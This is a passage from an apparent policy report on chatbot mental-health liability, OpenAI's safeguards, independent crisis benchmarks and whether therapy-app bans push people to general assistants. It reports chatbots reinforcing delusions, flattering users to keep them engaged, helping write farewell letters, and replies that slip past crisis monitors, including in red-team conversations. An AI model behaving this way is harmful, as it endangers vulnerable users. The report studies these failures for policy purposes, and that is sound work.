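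A missing warning also raises a causation problem, because a warning helps only if somebody would have acted on it. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Character Technologies objected that she hadn't shown a habit of reading warnings or using parental controls, but Conway didn't require a complaint to show this. The Raines similarly allege that a warning would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use. If the user were a 19-year-old living alone, the family would have to argue that a warning would have changed the behaviour of the person in crisis, which is less plausible.

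### Damages

The Raines seek two kinds of compensation. A *survival* claim belongs to the person who died and covers Adam's suffering before his death and his financial losses. A *wrongful-death* claim covers what the family lost. The Raines also seek punitive damages, which punish a company and require proof of something worse than carelessness. They allege that OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger to minors.

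Most people who get poor care from a chatbot have no comparable claim. Someone who felt worse after a month of talking to an assistant instead of seeing a doctor would struggle to prove a specific injury or put a value on it. California's two companion-chatbot laws let users bring some smaller claims, but only for breaches of the duties those laws impose.

### How malpractice differs

A therapist who accepts a client owes that client a duty of care, and a malpractice suit does not depend on whether therapy is a product. The main dispute is usually about what a competent therapist would have done, and other clinicians testify on that question. The standard covers the whole course of treatment, including whether the therapist asked about suicide, wrote down the answer and followed up.

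A chatbot company has no such relationship with the person typing. Florida law makes one party responsible for preventing another's suicide in only a few situations. One is when the first party has physical custody or control of the other, and Garcia conceded that the defendants never had this over Sewell. Conway instead found a duty because a company that releases a product with foreseeable risks, and can control those risks, must take precautions. The company owes that duty to users in general. It must make the product reasonably safe, but nobody there has to know that a particular user exists.

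Sewell's therapist owed him a duty but didn't know about the conversations that worried his mother most. The company processed all of those conversations on its servers but owed him a less personal duty. A plaintiff can try to close this gap by arguing that software that detects danger in one user's messages puts the company on notice about that user. The Raines' allegation about the 377 flagged messages could support this argument, although they use it to argue that the design was defective.

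Malpractice law also has practical advantages for an injured client. Therapists usually carry insurance for these claims, and courts have decided many of them, so lawyers can estimate what a case is worth. By contrast, the lawyers who asked for the ChatGPT cases to be grouped told the court that appellate courts had decided very little about chatbots. But a malpractice suit concerns one therapist's mistake, while a finding that ChatGPT's design is defective could affect everyone who uses it.

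If a therapist gives a client a chatbot to use between sessions and the client is harmed, both kinds of law could apply. The client could sue the therapist for choosing or supervising the tool badly, and sue the developer over the tool itself.

### Florida and eight other states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their state courts. The eight states use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

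The eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The harms they list include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice, and reinforcing delusions. They also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people come to depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

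State suits alleging deception may avoid the hardest part of the Raines' case, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a death. The state mainly has to prove what the company told the public and that it was misleading. It can, for example, compare the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app with what the company knew about the risks. But if a court found only the advertising unlawful, OpenAI might satisfy it by promising less and giving franker warnings, without changing how ChatGPT behaves. Penalties also normally go to the state, so a win wouldn't compensate the families.

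The nine courts may issue conflicting orders, which would give OpenAI a reason to settle with all the states at once, as Meta did in August over its social media products.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the people with claims

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court document in which Character Technologies blamed its October bankruptcy on the high cost of developing its business, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

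The pause on lawsuits applies fully to families, because the exception that may let Pennsylvania continue its licensing case is only for governments. Someone with a claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy court by a deadline and then wait with the other creditors. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. Injured users are normally unsecured creditors, who share what is left.

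There may not be much money to pay families' claims. The winning bid for the app, the brand and the models was a little over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. If, for example, $10 million remained for unsecured creditors with $200 million in claims, a family owed $4 million would receive $200,000. The company's insurance could add to that if it covers these claims.

The buyer is unlikely to make up the difference. Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take a company's assets free of earlier claims, because otherwise nobody would pay much for them. The new owner would be responsible for harm the chatbot causes after the sale, but probably not for a death in 2025. In their October notice to the court, the attorneys general don't claim compensation on any family's behalf.

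Claimants can still pursue other defendants, because the pause usually protects only the bankrupt company. Conway allowed Garcia's claims to proceed against Google, which has far more money. But Google's licensing deal with Character Technologies dates from August 2024, and a plaintiff harmed long after that might find it harder to show that Google was involved.

The deadline for filing suit is another problem. In November 2025 the two law firms behind the first Character.AI suit told a California court that they represented several more families who hadn't yet filed. Those families have lawyers to track the deadline. But the app has more than 20 million monthly users, according to the attorneys general's notice, and some people with a claim may not connect an injury with the app until it is too late to sue.

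### The EU's new directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as one. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

Several provisions of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive fit chatbot cases. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also have a defect or causal link presumed by showing that it is likely. A family in the Raines' position would gain most from that last rule.

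The directive's recitals exclude information as such, for example the content of an e-book, so a company could still argue that a claim is really about what the chatbot wrote. Older products also stay under the old rules, so a chatbot released in 2025 would come under the directive only after a substantial modification, and lawyers will probably argue about which model updates qualify.

### Have the lawsuits changed the products?

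No court has ordered either company to redesign its chatbot in these cases, so any effect so far has come from pressure. The clearest example is Character Technologies, which announced in October 2025, five months after Conway's ruling, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. That removed the feature at the centre of Garcia's suit for the group she was most worried about. But the company also cited press reports and questions from regulators, and California had just enacted SB 243. The lawsuits probably mattered, since they generated much of the press coverage, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

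Some changes came before the suits. Character.AI's app lost its rating as suitable for 12-year-olds around August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, although Sewell had died by then and the company may have seen a suit coming. Other features remained after the suits were filed. Garcia complained in 2024 about characters that posed as licensed therapists, and Pennsylvania's investigator still found a self-described psychiatrist on the platform in 2026. The company had strong reason to fix this, and it would have been cheaper to fix than the problem of minors.

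The timing is closer at OpenAI. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). By the time it answered the complaint three months later, it had formed an expert council and introduced parental controls, which the Raines had asked for. The lawsuit very likely had something to do with the controls, though OpenAI could have been working on them already.

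OpenAI was also under pressure to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. On 14 October 2025, less than two months after the suit, Altman posted that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns and could now relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a more human-like personality for people who wanted one and, as age checks expanded, looser rules for verified adults. Adults make up most of the market, and a lawsuit about a 16-year-old gives a company a stronger reason to separate teenagers from adults than to change the product for everyone, which would leave the 19-year-old under the adult rules.

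Liability could also discourage companies from looking for danger. The 377 messages are damaging to OpenAI because its software flagged them and, according to the family, nobody acted. A company could avoid such evidence by acting on flags or by no longer flagging messages. Not flagging is risky for companies that offer companion chatbots in California and New York, because both states' laws require a crisis protocol.

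## ChatGPT: what OpenAI reports and what safeguards it has chosen

OpenAI searches its users' conversations for signs of danger, and in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it published estimates of how often it finds them. No chatbot law seems to have required it to do so. OpenAI also chose most of ChatGPT's safeguards itself, so ChatGPT is a good example of what people get when the law leaves nearly everything to the developer.

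### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users whose conversations show each of three kinds of trouble. OpenAI says it had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and more than one billion by September (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

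| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | At 900 million users | At one billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.5 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 700,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.5 million | 0.03% |

The numbers of people are based on the October 2025 shares, which may have changed since. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer ones. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show more than one sign.

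In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones, so the 19-year-old who writes that life feels pointless probably isn't among the 1.5 million. The figures are also weekly. Different people are in crisis at different times, so the total over a year must be higher, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much.

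To get the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how each kind of trouble appears in conversation, had clinicians review them, and used them to flag real conversations. Because such conversations are rare, small errors in flagging can distort the estimates a lot. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide and the software catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it flags about 1,300 people in all, or 0.13%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it flags about 2,200, or 0.22%, and nearly half of those are false alarms. OpenAI concedes that it has to tolerate some false positives and that the estimates may change materially. It didn't publish error rates with the estimates, so it's hard to say how far off they could be. But even if the true share were half the published one, it would still mean hundreds of thousands of people a week.

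### Emotional support as a share of all use

Far more people use assistants for ordinary emotional support than in a crisis, but company studies suggest that even this is a small share of use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning that people sought support, advice, coaching or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

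In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, so even 1.9% of those messages is roughly 340 million a week.

The share of users who bring personal problems to ChatGPT is probably much higher than the share of messages about them, because most of these users also ask about many other things. The reported totals work out at about 26 messages per person per week, or 2,600 for 100 typical users. At 1.9%, about 50 of those would be personal. Two people could have sent 25 each, or 25 people could have sent two each, so the percentage doesn't show how many people rely on ChatGPT for personal problems. The categories also overlap. If a depressed person asks why they wake at four every morning, the message may well be counted as a health question.

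### What ChatGPT does with a worrying message

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation, avoid confirming delusions, and steer people towards professional care. It deployed the main update on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the replies of different models.

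OpenAI estimates that, in real use, its new model's replies to suicidal users fall short of the company's own standard 65% less often than the mid-August version's did. It didn't give the rate for either version, so the number of bad replies that remain is unknown. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians counted 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

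OpenAI began testing a second safeguard, routing, in September 2025. When a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional topic, the system may send that message to a different model that OpenAI considers better suited to it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the developer Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT names the active model only if the user asks. Turley was responding to complaints from people attached to GPT-4o, so some users experienced the safeguard as losing a companion. It's unclear how much the current models still depend on routing.

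Crisis referral is older than both. ChatGPT shows a local helpline (988 in the United States) and is supposed to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI expanded its helpline referrals in October 2025.

These safeguards worked less well in long conversations, as OpenAI had acknowledged. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means 50% more safe replies, the earlier model gave safe replies at most two-thirds of the time on the new test. That test was presumably harder, so the two results shouldn't be read as a trend. They show how much a reliability figure depends on which conversations the company picks.

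The same update added *safety summaries*. A separate model writes short factual notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier chats, and ChatGPT consults them only when a serious risk comes up. For example, it can answer a question about painkillers more carefully because of what the user wrote a few days earlier. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39%. OpenAI rated the notes 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is a good score, but a note could still get someone's history wrong.

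In October 2025, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT with the major training update, and eleven days later Altman promised to relax most of the mental-health restrictions for adults. It is hard to tell from outside the company which restrictions changed.

### Parents, ages and emergency contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off memory, and get a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress.

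Teenagers can get around age-based safeguards by lying about their age. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced software that guesses whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). It considers the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, patterns of use, and the times of day when the person is active. If it judges that the user is a minor, OpenAI limits content such as graphic violence, romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI also applies these safer settings when it isn't sure. An adult can undo a wrong guess by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. The 19-year-old might well be given the teenage version, since many 17-year-olds are also awake at 2 a.m.

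Age estimation also lets OpenAI loosen the rules for adults. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* reported that the rollout came as the company prepared to allow adult content in an "adult mode", which an executive expected in early 2026.

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers drew criticism this autumn. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on failures of the alerts, just as OpenAI was publishing its first report on teenagers' use. That same week, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after tests in which it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, but it also proposed a ballot measure jointly with OpenAI earlier in the year, so it doesn't oppose the company reflexively. A failed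 alert is especially bad because a parent who hears nothing can't tell whether the child is fine or the detector missed something.

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The user names one adult in the settings.
2. That person has a week to accept, or the feature stays off.
3. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
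4. A small team of trained people reviews the case, ideally within an hour.
5. If they agree that it's serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

Human review reduces false alarms, and leaving out the transcript protects privacy. But the feature only helps the 19-year-old if they set it up when they were feeling better and the friend accepted. An NPR reporter looked for the feature in September and found that setting it up could be challenging for somebody in crisis (Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*).

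The human team may also be too small to review cases quickly. If only 1% of the 1.5 million people in the suicide row had a trusted contact and the software sent each of their cases for review, there would be 15,000 cases a week, or about 90 an hour around the clock. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. That may not be the team that handles trusted contacts, but the account is a reason to doubt that OpenAI meets its one-hour target until the company publishes how often it does.

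### What independent tests find

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the broadest outside test on 31 August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and had them talk to 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026, producing more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

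The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they tried more often to connect the user with human help. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because every model was tested with the same simulated users, this is much better evidence of progress than OpenAI's before-and-after figures. However, Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer interface, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used.

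The remaining failures mostly occur when users ask for help with a task. A model that would never encourage suicide may still help write a farewell letter, or a short story whose details suggest that it's about the user. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply, such as a suggestion to seek support followed by the letter. This is an improvement over older models, which were more likely to supply the letter alone, but a monitor that only checks for a crisis line would pass these mixed replies along with the safe ones.

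Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the same companies' developer interfaces and found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps weren't generally safer. This casts some doubt on how much protection OpenAI's safeguards add, since the company presents them as layers on top of the model. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because a simulated user probably has no linked parent or trusted contact for the system to notify.

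*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures how complete the help is. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for the team at Scale AI. Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten items, each weighted from 1 to 20. For example, if asking about immediate danger is worth 20 points, naming a crisis service 10 and showing compassion 10, a reply that asks about danger and shows compassion but names no service scores 75%. The team ran 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others three times each, and a panel of three AI judges marked the replies by majority vote. In a calibration sample, the panel agreed with the clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other.

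The median model scored 71.4%, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model passed 94.5% of the checks on avoiding harmful content, but models were much worse at acting, scoring 46% on calming the situation down. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model recognised the crisis perfectly by the clinicians' criteria, it then missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Only 5.5% of those conversations, or about 2% of the crises that models fully recognised, offered no route to a human at all.

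The clinicians' model answers scored 98.7%, but a therapist replying in real time wouldn't score that, because an AI system drafted the answers from the checklist and the clinicians then revised them. The ranking is also sensitive to reply length, and Rein and colleagues concede there is only weak evidence that the score matches a clinician's overall judgement of a reply. The low scores for calming people down are more convincing than the exact totals, since one AI model already reaches 74.6% on that measure and the others could presumably learn to.

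In May 2026 the company Mpathic published a suicide benchmark, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs, and they missed more clues when an eating disorder came up as dieting or fitness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses.

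### Long conversations

Common Sense Media (2025) warned in its November assessment of chatbots for teenagers that good single answers hid failures over several turns. The 2026 evidence is consistent with this but limited. In DistressBench, conversations with several turns scored 68.5%, compared with 74.2% for single exchanges. Nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages, and clinicians couldn't agree reliably on which turn went wrong, so the team didn't offer an explanation for the gap.

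Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately pushed a small Google model towards failure. Eighteen contained at least one violation. The most common was flattery that kept the user engaged, followed by emotional dependence and reinforced psychosis. A model can therefore pass ordinary safety tests and still fail under long pressure. We can't tell from these conversations how often this happens to real users, who aren't trying to break the system, or whether ChatGPT would do better.

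Transluce's test conversations average about 20 messages, counting both sides. By his family's account, Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months, eventually exchanging hundreds of chats a day. None of these tests comes close to that amount of use.

Older tests are mainly useful as history. In one from 2025, general assistants failed to refer simulated teenagers to a resource such as a helpline in about a quarter of conversations (Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*). Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes a test of six models on 180 high-risk prompts, for which four clinicians developed the scoring. None of the six met basic clinical safety standards, according to Sentio's *Original Research*. Those prompts and scoring rules differ from the 2026 ones, so the difference between the results doesn't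 measure progress.

### What outsiders can't check

Researchers can test how ChatGPT replies to a made-up person, but only OpenAI can recompute the 0.15% figure or count how many people have a trusted contact, how many alerts went out, how many came too late and how many were wrong. OpenAI's published tests don't provide these numbers either. When it added evaluations for under-18s in August 2026, OpenAI warned that the results came from unusually difficult cases and weren't estimates of how often failures happen in normal use.

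Transluce got closer than anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. It has published a dataset of those patterns and a template of its agreements with the companies. This improves openness, but the companies did the scanning and can decline next time. Under strict privacy rules, an auditor with legal access could instead have clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, which would give the missing error rates.

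### Whether any law keeps the safeguards in place

If SB 243 covers ChatGPT, as it probably does, OpenAI must keep its crisis referrals in California and eventually report how many it makes. Neither that law nor New York's two companion laws require OpenAI to estimate how many users are suicidal, psychotic or dependent on the product. For verified adults, they don't require routing, safety summaries, trusted contacts or training with clinicians either, so under these laws OpenAI could end all of these and keep the helpline.

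Minors in California will have firmer protection starting in July 2027, when SB 1119's crisis duty takes effect. Alerting a linked parent is one way to meet that duty, so OpenAI will have a legal reason to keep its alerts for teenage users working.

Consumer-protection law adds a weak constraint for everyone. If OpenAI advertised a safeguard and then dropped it without saying so, a state could call the advertising deceptive. Eight states now make a similar argument about the company's broader safety claims. OpenAI could avoid such a challenge by announcing the change or by promising less from the start.

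New York's upcoming ban on using what a minor disclosed in earlier sessions seems to cover safety summaries, so OpenAI may have to switch off this safeguard for teenagers in the state.

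## Do restrictions on therapists and therapy apps send people to general assistants?

The displacement objection depends on four claims: a law removes a tool or makes it harder to get; people would otherwise have used that tool; they switch to a general assistant, rather than to a person, another app or nothing; and the switch leaves them worse off. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, an app might have had almost no users in Illinois, or its users might have gone back to talking to family.

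Limits on therapists' own software and bans on therapy chatbots could send people to general assistants in different ways, so they need separate answers. The number of people who already confided in chatbots before the restrictions matters for both, because the restrictions can't have caused that use.

### Many people used chatbots this way before the laws

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people aged 12 to 21 conducted before the Illinois act took effect in August 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the same age group conducted afterwards. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of adults. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues,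 2026) reports a survey of adults under 50 from a commercial online panel. The largest recent survey, by West Health and Gallup, asked about physical and mental health together (HealthDay, 2026).

| Survey | Sample | Date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,058 people aged 12–21 | February–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
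| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 adults aged 18–49 | October 2025 | Uses AI for mental-health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| HealthDay (Gallup) | More than 5,500 adults | October–December 2025 | Uses AI for physical or mental health information | One in four |
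| KFF | 1,343 adults | February–March 2026 | Used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year | 16% |

So about one young person in eight had sought this kind of help some five months before the Illinois act. Among those aged 18 to 21 the share was 22%, although only 147 people in that group answered. The follow-up paper dates the first survey to 2024, which would make the gap longer.

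The act can explain little of the rise to 19% that followed it, because both samples are national and Illinois has less than 4% of the country's people. The second survey also added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and the share of people who say they have *ever* done something tends to rise each year. Regular use hardly changed. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second, but these users made up between 8% and 9% of all young people both times.

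The adult figures depend heavily on the question and the sample. Ueda and colleagues found twice as many people using AI in a typical week as KFF found in a year. Their sample excludes people over 50, only 8% of whom told KFF they had used AI this way, and paid online survey respondents are probably unusually comfortable with software. The researchers also counted "personal difficulties" as mental-health concerns. KFF's 16% is the safer estimate for adults as a whole.

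Legislators often hear a higher figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) cites a paper that Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues published in July 2025, a few weeks before the Illinois act. Nearly half of its respondents with mental-health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most of those found it helpful. Rousmaniere's team surveyed people who already used AI models, so the figure overstates use among all people with mental-health conditions. It is still good evidence that people were turning to chatbots for support before the bans.

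### Why people ask a chatbot, and whether they also see a therapist

People use AI for health questions mainly because it is fast. Of the adults who told KFF they had used AI for physical or mental health, 65% gave quick or immediate advice as a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Another 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 29% cited cost and 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment. Among uninsured people, 30% had used AI for their mental health, compared with 14% of insured people. In the Gallup survey, 27% of recent users hadn't wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% couldn't pay for one.

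Restrictions on therapy apps could plausibly send some people to general assistants. Someone who wants free help within a minute will probably replace one chatbot with another, because a therapist with a waiting list can't offer that. But free, immediate help would also draw people to general assistants in a state with no restrictions.

Many of these people also have a therapist. KFF found that 42% of those who had used AI for mental health followed up with a professional. In the later survey by McBain and colleagues, young people who had recently talked to a clinician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot (28%), even after adjusting for age, sex, race and region. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people who use chatbots in this way, found that 42% were in treatment and another 40% had been before. Of those in treatment,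 64% hadn't told their therapist about the chatbot.

The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026, and 77% reported that their patients used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Only 6.3% of the psychologists it approached completed the survey, and psychologists whose patients used AI may have been more likely to respond.

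Chatbots may also draw some people away from therapy. Ueda and colleagues asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional whether their visits had changed since they started using AI. Visits had fallen for 28%, risen for 14% and stayed the same for the rest. This doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because most of the 511 had already left treatment, and people leave for many reasons. Among those currently in treatment, 26% were going more often and 16% less often. These changes happened without any law restricting the respondents' therapists.

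### Limits on therapists' software

A rule about a therapist's software can send a client to ChatGPT only if the software had been helping to keep the client in therapy.

Therapists' use of AI is growing fast but is still modest. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey, 56% of psychologists had used AI at work, up from 29% a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). Monthly use rose from 11% to 29% (Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*). Psychiatrists, whom the Illinois limits don't cover, use it less. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), with more than 2,000 respondents, found that most didn't use AI in their practice. The most common uses were clinical note-taking (26%) and administrative tasks (16%).

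Psychologists seem to use AI for similarly routine work. Michigan Public describes Winkelspecht, a child psychologist in Delaware who began experimenting with AI partly to understand what young patients were using. Winkelspecht now uses it to write letter templates and do office work. Neither survey suggests that many therapists had handed client conversations over to a chatbot before any state banned the practice.

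Losing a note-taking tool could send some clients elsewhere if therapists had less time to see them. A psychologist who sees 25 clients a week and saves five minutes on each note frees about two hours, enough for two more clients. If every psychologist who uses AI monthly had been saving this much time and filling it with clients, a state ban on all AI in therapy would reduce the number of people the profession sees by about 2%. This is a generous estimate, because using a tool once a month doesn't save two hours a week, and tired therapists may prefer to rest rather than see more clients.

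Illinois and Nevada allow AI note-taking, and the main extra burden is Illinois's written consent form. A few clients will refuse consent and a few therapists will find the form a nuisance, but neither seems likely to send a noticeable number of people to a general assistant.

The argument is stronger for the things Illinois does forbid. A clinic could have offered its clients a supervised chatbot to use between appointments. Because it can't, the argument goes, a client who feels desperate at 2 a.m. opens ChatGPT, and the therapist never learns what it replied. Szoke and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that consenting patients should have access to a tool with strong evidence behind it. But few if any clinics had built such a service, and clients in treatment already use chatbots in states that don't restrict therapists' use of AI. For now, there is no direct evidence that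 limits on therapists' software push people towards general assistants, and the proposed mechanism is weak.

The claim could become stronger if software starts to do more than write notes, for instance by sorting new referrals or handling routine check-ins. Banning those uses would then reduce the number of appointments more than a ban on automated notes does today. California's vetoed bill, which would have limited the use of AI in triage, came closest to this problem.

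### What Ash's British users did next

The case that restrictions send people to general assistants is stronger for bans on therapy chatbots, because a ban sometimes removes the product. Ash blocked new users in Illinois when the act took effect, but Earkick changed its wording and stayed. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wondered in the Daily Herald whether AI companies could comply just by adding disclaimers to their websites.

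Nobody has published a study of what Ash's users in Illinois did afterwards, but there is one from Britain. Slingshot AI withdrew the app there in January 2026 because it was unclear whether regulators would treat it as a medical device, though no law forced the company to leave. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, emailed 7,415 adults chosen at random from those who had used the app in its last 90 days. The survey ran in February and March, and 393 people replied.

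They could name every source of support they had turned to since, and 40% named general assistants. When asked which one they had relied on most, 27% chose a general assistant, 16% friends, family or a partner, 8% private therapists, 5% other well-being apps and 5% the National Health Service. Another 26% had sought no support.

Stamatis and colleagues rightly emphasise how few people went to professional services. But 32% relied mainly on another person, whether a professional, a friend, a family member or a support group, which is slightly more than the share who relied mainly on a general assistant. The British data therefore support a modest form of the claim, that a general assistant is the most common single replacement when a therapy chatbot disappears, but most people don't make it their main one.

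Even that may be too much, because the survey didn't ask what people had used before Ash disappeared. Someone who had always used both Ash and ChatGPT would count among the 40% without having switched. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites a finding that about 37% of all British adults have turned to AI chatbots for mental health support. The two questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but former Ash users don't look very different from British adults in general.

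The 5.3% response rate is another problem. Those who replied had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, against two for those who didn't. Keen users presumably miss the app more and look harder for a substitute. Four of the five authors also worked for Slingshot, which would benefit if regulators concluded that removing its product was a mistake. They disclose this and report unflattering comments, including one user's complaint that Ash asked questions "non-stop" and never reached a resolution.

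The hardest claim to check is that people ended up worse off. Of those who answered, 60% felt their access to support had worsened, 32% saw no change and 8% thought it had improved. In the written comments, 23% of people called general assistants worse than Ash, often because they forgot earlier conversations or agreed too readily, while 16% found them about as good. Eight people had kept using Ash through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

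Over the past month, 42% of respondents had felt worse than usual and 26% had felt better. Without a comparison group, this is close to uninformative about the effect of losing Ash, since the month was in late winter and people who download a well-being app are often having a bad time. The share who felt worse was highest, at 57%, among people who had sought no support. Losing Ash could have caused that, but people who are getting worse also tend to withdraw from help. If losing Ash was the cause, the larger danger of a ban may be that people stop looking for help. The displacement objection focuses on ChatGPT and tends to leave out this risk.

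### An upper bound for Illinois

A rough upper limit on the number of people the Illinois act could have displaced is the number of adults in the state, multiplied by the share who used a banned tool and by the share of those users who would switch to a general assistant.

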